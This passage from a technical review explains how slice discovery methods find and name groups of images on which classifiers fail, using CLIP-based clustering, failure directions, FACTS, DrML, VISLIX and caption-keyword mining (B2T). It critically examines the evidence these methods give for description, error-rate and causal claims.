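# Naming error slices and spurious attributes with vision-language models

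## What it means to name an error slice

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Developers usually judge it by its average accuracy on pictures not used in training, but a high average can hide a group of pictures on which it keeps failing. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduces the problem with a well-known example from chest X-rays. Some classifiers trained to detect collapsed lungs rely on the chest drain, a device doctors typically use during treatment, so they often go wrong on X-rays of patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal.

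An error slice is a group of examples that share a describable attribute and on which a model does worse than it does on the whole class or dataset. One example is "collapsed lungs without a chest drain." Finding such groups by hand means looking through the model's mistakes and guessing what they share, so researchers have written algorithms, known as slice discovery methods, to find them. Many of the newer methods also use models that connect images to language to name each slice with a word or phrase for what its images have in common. Engineers act on these names, so it matters how often the named attribute is the true cause of the errors.

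### What goes in, what comes out, and the error gap

A slice discovery method needs a trained model and a set of labelled images that the model did not train on. It returns one or more groups of images and, if it names them, a phrase for each. The images have to be new because a model may make almost no mistakes on its training set. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), standard classifiers got at least 99.9% of the training images right even in the worst group, but on unseen images their accuracy in the worst group fell to 60.0% on one task and 41.1% on another.

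The error gap measures how bad the failure is. Take one class, say all the faces labelled blond, and call it *D*. Let Φ be every image in *D* that has the named attribute, whether or not the method put it in the slice. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, define

$$\text{gap}(\Phi) = \text{accuracy on } D - \text{accuracy on } \Phi$$

and count a name as correct when the gap exceeds a threshold, 20 points in their main analysis.

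Suppose *D* holds 1,000 blond faces, 900 of women and 100 of men. The model classifies 95% of the women (855 faces) and 45% of the men (45 faces) correctly, so its accuracy on the class is 90%. The error gap for "man" is 90 − 45 = 45 points. Men make up a tenth of the class but 55 of its 100 errors, and a naming method has to detect this imbalance.

The size of the gap also depends on how common the attribute is. If Φ makes up a share *p* of the class, then

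$$\text{gap}(\Phi) = (1-p)\,(\text{accuracy on the rest} - \text{accuracy on } \Phi).$$

If 500 of the 1,000 faces are men and the accuracies stay the same, accuracy for the whole class drops to 70% and the gap for "man" shrinks to 25 points, although the model does no better on men than before. Eyuboglu and colleagues instead compare the images inside a slice with those outside it, which gives a gap of 50 points in both cases, and they require a difference of 10 points for their trained models. Thresholds from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

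### The name and the cue behind it

The useful name for the error slice in this example is "man", but if the classifier has picked up a cue for blondness, that cue is "woman". *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023), which mines keywords from captions of misclassified images, says in a footnote that its keywords are technically the opposite of the biased concept.

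The usual terms for this come from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020). An image is bias-aligned if a rule that uses only the cue would classify it correctly, and bias-conflicting if that rule would get it wrong. Blond women, for example, are bias-aligned, and blond men are bias-conflicting. Naming methods start from errors, so they mostly name bias-conflicting images.

But a name sometimes identifies the misleading cue itself. Kim and colleagues also found the keyword "flower" for pictures of ants that a classifier had labelled as bees, where the flower points to the wrong class. Readers therefore have to work out whether the named attribute draws the model towards a wrong label or only marks the absence of a cue the model relies on. The two readings are equivalent for an attribute with two values, such as sex in these datasets, but not for backgrounds or objects.

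"Spurious attribute" needs a more careful definition because machine learning researchers use "spurious" in several senses. In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it comes from chance or a third variable rather than from one thing affecting the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and bright nights, which go together because both follow the phase of the moon. That correlation is stable, and someone could use it to make decent predictions. They surveyed machine learning papers and found that very few used a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was one a person would not use, or did social harm.

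Naming methods use a narrower working definition, in which a spurious attribute predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) makes this measurable. It calls an attribute spurious if it is easier to learn than the label and if a large share of the images that have it, typically at least 70% in its experiments, have the same label.

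The phrase "easier to learn" matters in that definition because a correlation in a dataset does not show that a model uses it. Nam and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit nearly always appears in its own colour. A classifier trained to read the digit scored 50.3% on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, against 96.4% for one trained without the correlation. A classifier trained to report the colour scored 99.97%, against 100% without the correlation. The correlation was present in both tasks, but it lowered accuracy substantially only when the classifier could learn the easier attribute, colour, in place of the digit.

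### How software gets from images to words

Most naming methods lean on CLIP, a model with two halves. One half turns an image *x* into a vector, φ_I(*x*), and the other turns a text *t* into a vector in the same space, φ_T(*t*). The measure of fit is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(x,t) = \frac{\phi_I(x)\cdot\phi_T(t)}{\lVert\phi_I(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi_T(t)\rVert}$$

A higher value means a closer match. The same formula lets CLIP classify images without further training. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) describes how to write a prompt such as "a photo of a landbird" for each class and pick the class whose prompt is closest to the image. Naming methods also average the similarity over a set of images to measure how well a word fits the set, and they rank a large collection of images by similarity to a phrase to find those that match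 it.

CLIP scores phrases but does not write them, so some methods use a captioner, a model that writes a sentence describing an image, and others use a language model to suggest attributes or summarize many captions. Each of these can miss relevant attributes. Kim and colleagues warn that captioners trained on web data may write uninformative captions for medical or satellite images, and an attribute that no caption mentions cannot become a keyword.

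In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) raise the deeper objection that the captioner and the language model are separate from the classifier under test, so their words are only indirectly linked to whatever went wrong inside it and may introduce other biases. Their alternative works only on classifiers that first predict human-readable concepts and then predict the label from those concepts, which rules out most ordinary classifiers. The objection is strong when a name is supposed to give the cause of the errors, but weaker when the aim is only to find a group with a high error rate, since anyone can measure the classifier's errors on that group regardless of where the name came from.

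### Three datasets that recur

Researchers mostly test these methods on datasets where they already know one right answer. For example, Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds and labeling each image waterbird or landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds against bamboo or broadleaf forest, so 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds.

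CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits with attribute labels. The usual task is to classify hair as blond or not blond, with sex as the spurious attribute. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men.

NICO++ contains ordinary photographs. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *NICO++*, searched the web for 80 categories in many settings ("dog sitting on grass") and kept about 232,400 of more than a million downloads, each after two annotators agreed on it. Yenamandra and colleagues cut it down to six classes and six contexts, such as water, rock and dim lighting, and tied each class to one context at three strengths. Their summary of the settings shows how much they differ:

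| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Images with the spurious attribute that carry its usual label | Bias-conflicting slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 2 | 95% | 2 |
| CelebA hair colour | 162,770 | 2 | 98% | 1 |
| NICO++ (75) | 9,349 | 6 | 75% | 30 |
| NICO++ (90) | 8,209 | 6 | 90% | 30 |
| NICO++ (95) | 7,839 | 6 | 95% | 30 |

CelebA has a single error slice because the strong correlation runs only from "male" to "not blond". A method that can name just one failure per class may do well on CelebA and still miss most of the slices in NICO++, where every class has five.

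*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains why ordinary training goes wrong on such data. Training minimises the average loss, and a small group, such as the 56 waterbirds on land, contributes only about 1% of it. If the background is easier to learn than the bird, the model can rely on the background without raising the average loss much. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy alongside average accuracy, where a group is one combination of label and attribute. The standard Waterbirds classifier of Sagawa and colleagues had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. For CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

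### Three claims behind one word

Someone who names a slice "man" may be making any of three claims. The description claim is that the images in the slice show men. The error-rate claim is that the model errs more on blond men in general. The causal claim is that changing the person's sex, and nothing else, would change the errors.

Looking at the slice can settle the description claim but not the error-rate claim, because the method chose those images partly because the model got them wrong. If 300 of the 1,000 blond faces wear hats and the model gets 270 of those right, its accuracy on them is 90%, the same as for the class. A method could still return 20 of the 30 misclassified faces with hats as a slice. "Wearing a hat" would describe that slice exactly, but the error gap would be zero. In a user study, Johnson and colleagues found no significant association between how many images in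 a slice fitted a person's description and whether the model did worse on images matching that description. Supporting the error-rate claim requires images with the attribute that were not selected for their errors.

Even a large, repeatable gap doesn't show what causes the errors. Suppose nearly all the blond men have short hair and the model responds to hair length. New batches of ordinary photographs would keep showing the 45-point gap for "man", but the model would correctly label the same man with long hair and mislabel a woman with equally short hair. Bell and Wang describe a popular view of causation on which one thing causes another if intervening on the first changes the second. They point out that a training set is a static snapshot of the world, so it doesn't allow interventions. Testing an attribute this way requires making or finding images in which only that attribute differs.

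Better accuracy after retraining is weak evidence that an error slice was named correctly, because a stand-in for the right attribute can also raise accuracy. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues retrained a classifier to do well on its worst group, but defined the groups by "wearing lipstick" and four unrelated attributes instead of "male". Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 37.8% for standard training and 86.7% when "male" was used.

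A gap can also arise without a spurious attribute. Eyuboglu and colleagues list two other common causes: groups that are rare in the training data and groups with many wrong labels. Kim and colleagues found wrong labels in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, when the keyword "bee" came up for images labelled "fly". The pictures showed bees, so the classifier was right and the remedy was to correct the labels.

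### What a wrong name costs

Johnson and colleagues describe a company about to put an object detector into self-driving cars. An engineer runs a slice discovery method on dash-cam photographs, looks at the groups, and concludes that the detector misses stop signs in snow. The company might then send cars to snowy regions to gather more data, or delay the launch there. If the detector actually does just as well in snow, the company has wasted that effort, and retraining on the extra data may make the detector worse on other groups.

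How much evidence the company needs depends on what it plans to do. Delaying the launch makes sense if the detector misses more signs in snow, whatever the reason. To justify gathering snowy photographs, the company also needs evidence that the snow causes the misses. If the cause is instead the dim light of winter afternoons, the company may pay for the new photographs and still have a detector that misses signs at dusk in July.

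The natural first step is therefore to propose a name, either from the errors themselves or from a language model's list of likely attributes. The second is to check the name by measuring the error gap on images that weren't used to propose it. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for object detection and segmentation, combines these two steps in one procedure that generates hypotheses and then verifies them statistically. If the name passes, the third step is to test whether the attribute causes the errors, using images in which, as far as possible, only that attribute changes. Retraining comes last because it takes the most resources and depends most on having the right attribute.

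## Clustering errors in an embedding space and then naming the clusters

One way to propose a name is to group similar mistakes and then look for words that fit each group. Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, embeds the images, clusters them, and then describes the clusters. It needs only the classifier's predictions, so engineers can also use it on a model whose internals they can't see.

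### Domino step by step

CLIP first turns each validation image into a vector. If the vector is long, the software shortens it to 128 numbers that preserve most of the variation between images.

The software then fits a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of clusters, each with its own centre and spread. An ordinary mixture model would sort the images by appearance alone and could put mistakes and correct predictions in the same cluster. Eyuboglu and colleagues tried adding the classifier's loss to each vector as an extra number, but this often failed, probably because the other numbers drowned it out. Domino instead gives each cluster a typical appearance, a distribution of true labels and a distribution of predicted labels. It looks for the clusters that maximise

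$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{k} P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,\big[P(y_i\mid S_j)\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)\big]^{\gamma}$$

Here *P*(*S_j*) is the share of images in cluster *j*, *z_i* is the vector of image *i*, *y_i* is its true label and *ŷ_i* is the classifier's predicted label. The exponent γ sets how much the labels count relative to appearance and defaults to 10.

Suppose a misclassified image fits the appearance of cluster A 100 times better than that of cluster B. The wrong label it received makes up 5% of the predictions in A and 80% in B, and the clusters are otherwise equal. With γ = 1, the odds are 100 × 0.05/0.80, or about 6 to 1 in favour of A. With γ = 10, the ratio 0.05/0.80 is raised to the tenth power, and the odds become about 11 billion to 1 in favour of B. The default is less extreme than this example suggests, because with 128 numbers per image, two clusters can differ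 in fit by far more than a factor of 100. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering γ when the images in a slice seem to have nothing in common and raising it when the slices don't have high error rates.

By default the software fits 25 clusters and returns those in which the true and predicted labels differ most. It names each one with the formula

$$\text{name}(j)=\arg\max_{t}\;\phi_T(t)\cdot(\bar z_j-\bar z_c)$$

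where *z̄_j* is the average image vector in the cluster, *z̄_c* is the average for the cluster's most common class, and φ_T(*t*) is the vector of a candidate text *t*. Without the subtraction, a cluster of misclassified blond men would mostly attract phrases about blond faces. Subtracting the class average leaves whatever sets the cluster apart from its class.

The errors influence which images enter the cluster, but the name depends only on how those images look compared with the class. If the men in the cluster also tend to wear ties, "tie" and "man" may both score well, and the formula cannot show which one the classifier responds to. A name from Domino is therefore evidence only for the description claim.

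### One direction of failure per class

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) use the classifier's errors in the naming step. For each class, they train a linear support vector machine on the CLIP vectors of validation images to find the flat boundary that best separates the images the classifier got right from those it got wrong. The direction perpendicular to this boundary runs from easy images to hard ones.

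To name that direction, the software takes a general caption *r*, such as "a photo of a person", and a more specific one *c*, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". It computes

$$\hat c = \frac{c-r}{\lVert c-r\rVert}$$

from their CLIP vectors and picks the caption whose *ĉ* points furthest towards the errors. An attribute that is equally common among correct and incorrect images doesn't help separate them, so "tie" would score low if the classifier also got plenty of people with ties right. But if nearly all the men wear ties and nobody else does, the method still can't tell the two attributes apart.

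The boundary also measures how consistent the errors are. If it predicts the classifier's mistakes well on images it wasn't fitted to, the class probably has a systematic failure. If it does no better than chance, an engineer has little reason to trust the caption. When Jain and colleagues trained classifiers on versions of CelebA that varied in how strongly age and sex were correlated, the boundary's score rose with the strength of the correlation.

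In one test of the method, a classifier had to tell old faces from young ones after training on data in which most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images that the method flagged as likely errors. In another test, each of 20 broad classes lacked most of its pictures of one subclass, such as beavers in "aquatic mammals". The caption for that subclass ranked first in 80% of the classes. This naming task was easy, though, because each class had only five subclasses to choose from and the right answer was always on the list.

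Their chest X-ray experiment had no planted error slice for the method to find. Among patients without effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, the method flagged blurrier and darker images, many of them taken from front to back. Front-to-back images made up 38% of the class, 55% of the classifier's errors and 60% of the flagged images. The classifier got 12.6% of the class wrong, so these shares imply an error rate of about 18% on front-to-back images and 9% on the rest. The error gap, which compares front-to-back images with the whole class, is about 6 points (18.3 − 12.6), well below the 20 that Johnson and colleagues require. The cause is also uncertain. Back-to-front images are usually clearer but require the patient to stand, so the classifier may be responding to the position, the blur or signs of more serious illness.

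A single boundary per class can describe only one failure per class. If a classifier does badly on blond men and on blond people in dim light, the method returns one direction that may mix the two failures or miss one of them. Jain and colleagues leave separating multiple failures to future work.

### Making the bias worse before clustering

Domino and the failure directions both rely on the classifier making enough mistakes of the same kind. A large network can memorise unusual training images, which hides its dependence on the spurious attribute. Yenamandra and colleagues found that a standard classifier trained on the most strongly biased version of NICO++ was only 0.1 points less accurate on bias-conflicting training images than on bias-aligned ones.

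Their method, FACTS, therefore trains a separate classifier with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that pushes a network towards simple rules, such as relying on the background. The same accuracy difference grew to 23 points in this classifier. FACTS tries several penalty strengths and keeps the one for which the probability of the correct label varies most between images of the same class. High variation suggests that the classifier is confidently right about some images and confidently wrong about others, and measuring it requires no attribute labels.

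FACTS then fits a mixture model to each class separately. Like Domino, it uses CLIP vectors, but it combines them with the biased classifier's full set of output scores instead of its predicted label. The scores carry more information, since two images of birds can get the same label even if one scores much higher for it than the other. On the same version of NICO++, Yenamandra and colleagues measured precision@10, the share of a slice's top ten images that belong to the true slice, with different inputs. CLIP vectors alone gave 0.38, and adding the predicted label did not improve this. The output scores gave 0.58 alone and 0.62 with CLIP vectors, so most of the useful information came from the biased classifier.

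FACTS names its clusters with the caption keywords of Kim and colleagues, which produced labels such as "birds: water" and "birds: sunset". These names describe images that a deliberately biased classifier handles poorly. The classifier to be deployed may handle some of them well, so its accuracy on each group needs to be measured separately. The method also assumes that each image has at most one spurious attribute, which is false for a photograph of a bird on water at sunset.

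### Testing a classifier with sentences

Clustering can find only failures that occur in the available images. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) introduces DrML, which replaces the images with text. It works on classifiers that take CLIP image vectors as input. Since CLIP places texts in the same space, an engineer can give such a classifier the vector for "a photo of a gull in a bamboo forest" and see which label it predicts. The engineer lists attributes, the software combines them into sentences, and the combinations with the lowest average probability for the correct label become the suspected error slices.

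It isn't obvious that this should work, because CLIP's image and text vectors lie in separate regions, and the distance between them is called the modality gap. On a collection of captioned everyday photographs, Zhang and colleagues found an average distance of 1.18 between a photograph and its own caption. Because CLIP vectors have length 1, that corresponds to a cosine similarity of only about 0.3.

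The classifier can still transfer from images to text if the gap is nearly the same for every pair. Write *x* for an image vector, *y* for the vector of its caption and *g* = *x* − *y* for the gap. A linear classifier with weights *w* then gives the caption the score

$$w\cdot y = w\cdot x - w\cdot g$$

which equals the image's score if *w*·*g* is zero. Zhang and colleagues found that the differences between images run almost at right angles to the gap. Any weight in the direction of *g* therefore does nothing to distinguish one image from another, and the usual penalty on large weights removes it. They prove that the transfer is exact for a linear classifier trained with a squared loss and such a penalty, provided that the gap is constant and that the image vectors average zero in the remaining directions.

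In practice, the gap between image and text embeddings varies from pair to pair. The gap for a single pair had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 with the mean gap, and averaging the gaps over all the pairs in a class raised this to 0.94. In a test on recognising 80 kinds of object, a linear classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, dropped from 0.68 on images to 0.54 on captions. Subtracting the average image vector from the images and the average text vector from the texts closes most of the gap, and raised the score on captions to 0.62.

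On Waterbirds, DrML predicted an accuracy of 33% for waterbirds on land, and the accuracy on real photographs was 32%. The method also estimates how much each attribute matters by comparing sentences with and without it, averaged over combinations of the other attributes. "Ocean" raised the predicted probability of "waterbird" by 0.31, and "bamboo forest" lowered it by 0.19. This supports a causal claim better than clustering does, because only one attribute changes at a time. But the method changes sentences, so any conclusion about photographs depends on how well the results transfer from text to images.

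DrML's accuracy predictions can be wrong, as an experiment with coloured shapes shows. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on only orange triangles and green squares. DrML predicted 16% accuracy for green triangles, and the classifier got 6% of the real images right. For pink triangles DrML predicted 50%, but the classifier got 99% right. Although DrML overestimated the error rate for pink triangles, Zhang and colleagues count them among the correctly identified error slices because the colour was absent from training. They also warn that attributes such as texture and orientation are hard to put into words. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) uses CLIP's text encoder in a similar way to probe faulty vision models, so its suggestions also need checking against real images.

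### Choosing the embedding, the clusters and the words

The embedding limits what the clusters can capture, since two images that differ only in something CLIP doesn't encode will end up close together. Jain and colleagues argue against using the classifier's own internal representation instead, even though it contains whatever the classifier uses. If a network has memorised the few older women in its training set, their vectors may look nothing like those of older women it has never seen. In tests with trained classifiers, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that CLIP beat the internal representation by nearly 15 points of precision@10. But a network trained on images alone did as well as CLIP, and the internal representation came much closer when the failure was due to a correlation. For finding spurious attributes, CLIP's main advantage seems to be that it also supplies words for naming the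 clusters. CLIP probably represents specialised images such as X-rays poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained separate embeddings on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports.

Using too few clusters can mix several failures in one cluster, while using too many will give some clusters high error rates by chance. FACTS fits 36 clusters per class, or 216 across the six classes of NICO++. If each cluster held 20 images and the classifier made random errors on 10% of all images, about nine clusters would have an error rate of 25% or more, and each would get a name.

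The list of candidate texts matters at least as much. For ordinary photographs from ImageNet, Eyuboglu and colleagues put each of the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia into the phrase "a photo of ...". This list has no entry for a combination such as "a white cat on grass". For CelebA, they wrote 30 templates, had a language model fill in the blanks, and kept the 10,000 of 100,000 phrases to which the model assigned the highest probability. This filter tends to remove unusual descriptions, even though a classifier may fail on images with an unusual attribute.

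Domino chooses names from a fixed list of phrases and returns the best-scoring one even when none fits. If the list lacked "bamboo", Domino could name a cluster of waterbirds against bamboo "panda". In tests on photographs with planted failures, it ranked the right name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of failure, and among its top ten in 49% to 57%.

### Names from language models

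Newer systems avoid the fixed list by having language models write the description. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) does this for object detectors, which have to find each object in a picture and draw a box around it. A detector can miss a car or report one that isn't there, and one photograph may contain several such errors, so a single vector for the whole picture isn't enough. VISLIX embeds a crop of the detected object and a second crop twice as large to include its surroundings. It then looks for dense clusters among the errors and sets isolated errors aside.

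To explain a cluster, the vision-language model LLaVA first answers fixed questions about each error, such as what the lighting is like or whether something blocks the view. GPT-3.5 then asks up to ten rounds of follow-up questions and writes an explanation for that error. Finally, GPT-3.5 summarises the most typical explanations in the cluster. For a car detector, the resulting slices included airport scenes, buses and motorcycles.

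Six engineers who tried the system generally liked it, but two said its explanations could be superficial. Some explanations were also wrong. For one slice from a dog detector, the system attributed the errors to the detector mistaking towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues think it more likely that these objects hid part of the dog or that the detector's box covered only part of it. Neither language model can test its explanation on the detector, so the stated cause is a guess based on the pictures.

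One engineer suspected that snow was causing the car detector to fail and searched for snow. The system returned 13 errors and calculated a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which imply only three correct detections in the group. But the search covers only the explanations of errors, and the system then adds correct detections that lie close to those errors in the embedding space. Snowy pictures in which the detector worked well could easily have been left out, so these figures don't show that the detector does worse in snow.

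Yan and colleagues also retrained a person detector on training images that resembled eight slices the engineers had chosen. Its mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, rose from 75.4% to 78.5% when they selected images by the written descriptions, and to 78.8% when they selected them by visual similarity alone. An extra round of training on the original data lowered the score to 72.7%. The gain is evidence that the clusters were useful, but little evidence that their names were right.

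### Names from medical reports

Hospital images often come with text that doctors have already written. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) applies Domino's likelihood to chest X-rays, but joins the image vector to vectors for the radiologist's report and for metadata such as the position from which the image was taken. The candidate names for a slice are words that are more prominent in the slice's reports or metadata than in those of correctly classified images from the same class.

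Liu and colleagues planted three failures and repeated each experiment 100 times with different samples of 1,000 training and 300 test images. In the first failure, medical devices were correlated with the absence of a collapsed lung. In the second, enlarged hearts seen from the side were rare in training. In the third, 30% of the abnormal frontal images had the wrong label. The table gives the average precision@10 for some of the combinations they tried.

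| Input to the clustering | Correlation with devices | Rare side views | Wrong labels on frontal views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Report and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| Metadata only | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| No clustering: share of all errors with the attribute | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

The score of 0.909 for side views is less impressive because the metadata record the view directly. For wrong labels, clustering the images alone did no better than taking all the errors together, and clustering the metadata alone produced no valid slice in more than half the runs. The scores are also optimistic because Liu and colleagues allowed up to five slices per run and reported the one that best matched the planted failure. An engineer who didn't already know the failure couldn't choose a slice that way.

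The words were often informative. "Tube" and "line" came up for the devices, and "lateral" for the side views. The most consistent word for the frontal images with wrong labels was "portable". Liu and colleagues accept it because portable X-rays are taken from front to back, which is a frontal view. But back-to-front X-rays are frontal too, so an engineer who took the word literally would check only some of the affected images and might blame the portable machine for a labelling problem.

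## Mining keywords from captions of misclassified images

Domino can only return a phrase that is already on its list. Bias-to-Text (B2T), the keyword method of Kim and colleagues, instead draws candidate names from captions of the images. A captioning model describes every image that the classifier got wrong, and the most frequent words in those captions become the candidates.

### Captions, keywords and a score

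The software works on one class at a time. ClipCap, a fast captioner, writes a sentence for each misclassified validation image. YAKE, a program that extracts keywords from text, then picks up to 20 words or short phrases from all the captions together. For misclassified blond faces the list includes "man", but also "actor", "hair" and "premiere", because CelebA consists of celebrity portraits. B2T therefore scores each keyword *a* by how much better it fits the errors:

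$$s(a)=\frac{1}{|D_w|}\sum_{x\in D_w}\text{sim}(x,a)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x\in D_c}\text{sim}(x,a)$$

Here *D_w* is the set of images in the class that were misclassified, *D_c* is the set that were classified correctly, and sim is CLIP's cosine similarity. In the waterbird class, "species" scores close to zero because it fits all the photographs about equally well.

If every vector has length 1, the score equals φ_T(*a*) · (*x̄_w* − *x̄_c*), where *x̄_w* and *x̄_c* are the average vectors of the wrong and the correct images. This is almost Domino's naming formula, with all the errors in place of a cluster. The two methods therefore rank names in much the same way, but B2T has the advantage of taking its candidates from captions, so "bamboo forest" can come up without anyone having thought of it. However, B2T doesn't separate the errors into clusters, so a word that fits only a tenth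 of them raises the average only a little.

The method takes little compute. Captioning CelebA's 19,867 validation images took about half an hour on one graphics card, and the remaining steps took less than a minute.

### The Waterbirds evidence

To test the score, Kim and colleagues ranked the waterbird images by their similarity to each keyword and computed the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correctly classified image fits the keyword better than a randomly chosen misclassified one. A value of 0.5 means the keyword has nothing to do with the errors. "Bamboo" had a score of 2.85 and an AUROC of 0.29, so the misclassified image was the better fit in 71% of pairs. (Two cosines can't differ by more than 2, so the published scores must be on a larger scale, probably multiplied by 100.) Across the keywords, the correlation between score and AUROC was −0.95, and Kim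 and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how severe the bias is.

But the score and the AUROC both come from the same CLIP similarities for the same images. Suppose the similarities to a keyword follow a normal distribution in each group, with the same standard deviation σ. Then

$$\text{AUROC}(a)=F\!\left(-\frac{s(a)}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where *F* is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Whenever the score goes up, the AUROC goes down. A strong negative correlation would appear even if CLIP gave every green picture a high similarity to "bamboo". The figure of −0.95 therefore says little about whether the birds in the misclassified images really stand in front of bamboo, or whether the classifier does badly on such images in general.

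An appendix to the same paper contains a better check, the classifier's accuracy on images whose captions contain the keyword. The scores in the appendix differ slightly from those in the main text. The last column below gives the error gap.

| Class and its accuracy | Keyword | CLIP score | Accuracy with the keyword | Error gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond, 86.0% | man | 1.22 | 38.2% | 47.8 |
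| Waterbird, 75.6% | forest | 2.12 | 61.5% | 14.1 |
| Waterbird, 75.6% | branch | 1.20 | 35.7% | 39.9 |
| Landbird, 89.9% | ocean | 3.41 | 44.4% | 45.5 |
| Landbird, 89.9% | beach | 2.83 | 74.7% | 15.2 |
| Landbird, 89.9% | species in flight | −0.92 | 44.4% | 45.5 |

"Man" and "ocean" do well on both measures. "Forest" has the highest score of any waterbird keyword but misses the 20-point threshold of Johnson and colleagues, while "species in flight" has a negative score and a gap as large as that of "ocean". Over all 20 keywords listed for each class, the correlation between score and accuracy is −0.57 for landbirds and −0.06 for waterbirds. Two of the waterbird keywords have an accuracy of zero, presumably because they cover very few images, and without them the waterbird correlation is −0.40. The score carries some information about accuracy, but far less than the correlation of −0.95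 implies.

This is partly because the score doesn't depend on the number of errors. If a classifier misclassifies only five waterbirds and all five are in a forest, "forest" will score highly even though the classifier gets nearly every forest picture right.

Better evidence that the keywords reflect the classifier and not just the dataset comes from Kim and colleagues, who also ran B2T on classifiers that Sagawa and colleagues had trained to do well on their worst group. "Man" and "bamboo" disappeared from the keywords, and the score of "seagull" for landbirds fell from 3.10 to 1.85. The score of "forest" fell only slightly, from 2.27 to 1.97.

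### Ants on flowers and wardrobes in caves

Kim and colleagues then looked for failures that nobody had deliberately built into the data. On ImageNet, they tested CLIP itself, which classified images by choosing among class names. It labelled 30.0% of the ants correctly, and 20.9% of those whose captions mentioned a flower. This is the paper's best-known example, but the gap of 9 points makes it one of the weaker ones. CLIP often mistook horizontal bars for swings, and its accuracy on them fell from 70.8% overall to 9.5% when the caption contained "playground". It sometimes labelled stethoscopes as baby pacifiers, and its accuracy on them fell from 69.1% to 24.4% when the caption contained "baby".

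The scorer and the classifier in this test were different versions of CLIP, and ClipCap is also built on CLIP, so the three models may share some mistakes. "Bee" came up as a keyword for ants, with an accuracy of 12.9%. Some of those pictures may contain a bee, but in others the captioner may have confused the two insects, as the classifier did.

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household objects from homes with very different incomes. An ImageNet classifier recognised 60.7% of its wardrobes but none of those with the keyword "cave". One of these photographs came from a home in Tanzania with an income of $32 a month. ClipCap captioned it "the cave is full of surprises", and the classifier labelled it "poncho".

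Kim and colleagues explain that wardrobes in poorer homes often stand in dark places that look like caves. The keyword "cave" led them to a real pattern, but only because they looked at the pictures and knew the incomes. Taken literally, the keyword fails even the description claim, and a company would waste money photographing wardrobes in caves. "Fire", which came up for stoves, is a better name because the misclassified stoves often have an open fire.

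The choice of captioner matters more for subtle failures than for strong ones. Kim and colleagues tried five captioners, and all five produced "man", "forest", "bamboo" and "beach", but only ClipCap produced "rainforest" and "lake". On chest X-rays, ClipCap wrote captions such as "broken nose". Changing the model that scores the keywords keeps their order roughly the same but shifts the scale. "Face", which is useless for describing a group of blond faces, scored −0.28 with CLIP and 1.46 with BLIP-2. The second score is above the cutoff of 1.0 that Kim and colleagues use to choose keywords for retraining.

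### Where the keywords go wrong

In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) have people name the failures. Users see a class's correctly classified and misclassified images side by side and write a phrase that describes the failures. With this interface, the researchers found 31 ImageNet classes that each contained a group on which the classifier did badly. They then ran B2T on validation images of such classes to see whether it would find the same groups.

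Many of the top keywords nearly restated the class, such as "lamp" for spotlights and "goat" for bighorn sheep. Others covered very few images. The highest-scoring keyword for spotlights, "street lamp", described a single picture, and "baby shower" described three of the 50 bakeries. In the examples Lee and colleagues print, every keyword with only one image has an accuracy of zero, because B2T takes its keywords from the captions of misclassified images. If a word occurs in only one caption, that image must be misclassified. Requiring a minimum number of images would remove most of these keywords, and testing on new images would expose the rest.

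B2T's top keyword did not match the Clarify phrase for any of the 31 classes, and that phrase appeared in B2T's top ten for only 5 of them. The classifier's accuracy was 21.1% on images that fitted the Clarify phrases and 45.2% on images that fitted B2T's top keywords, so the people using Clarify had found much harder groups.

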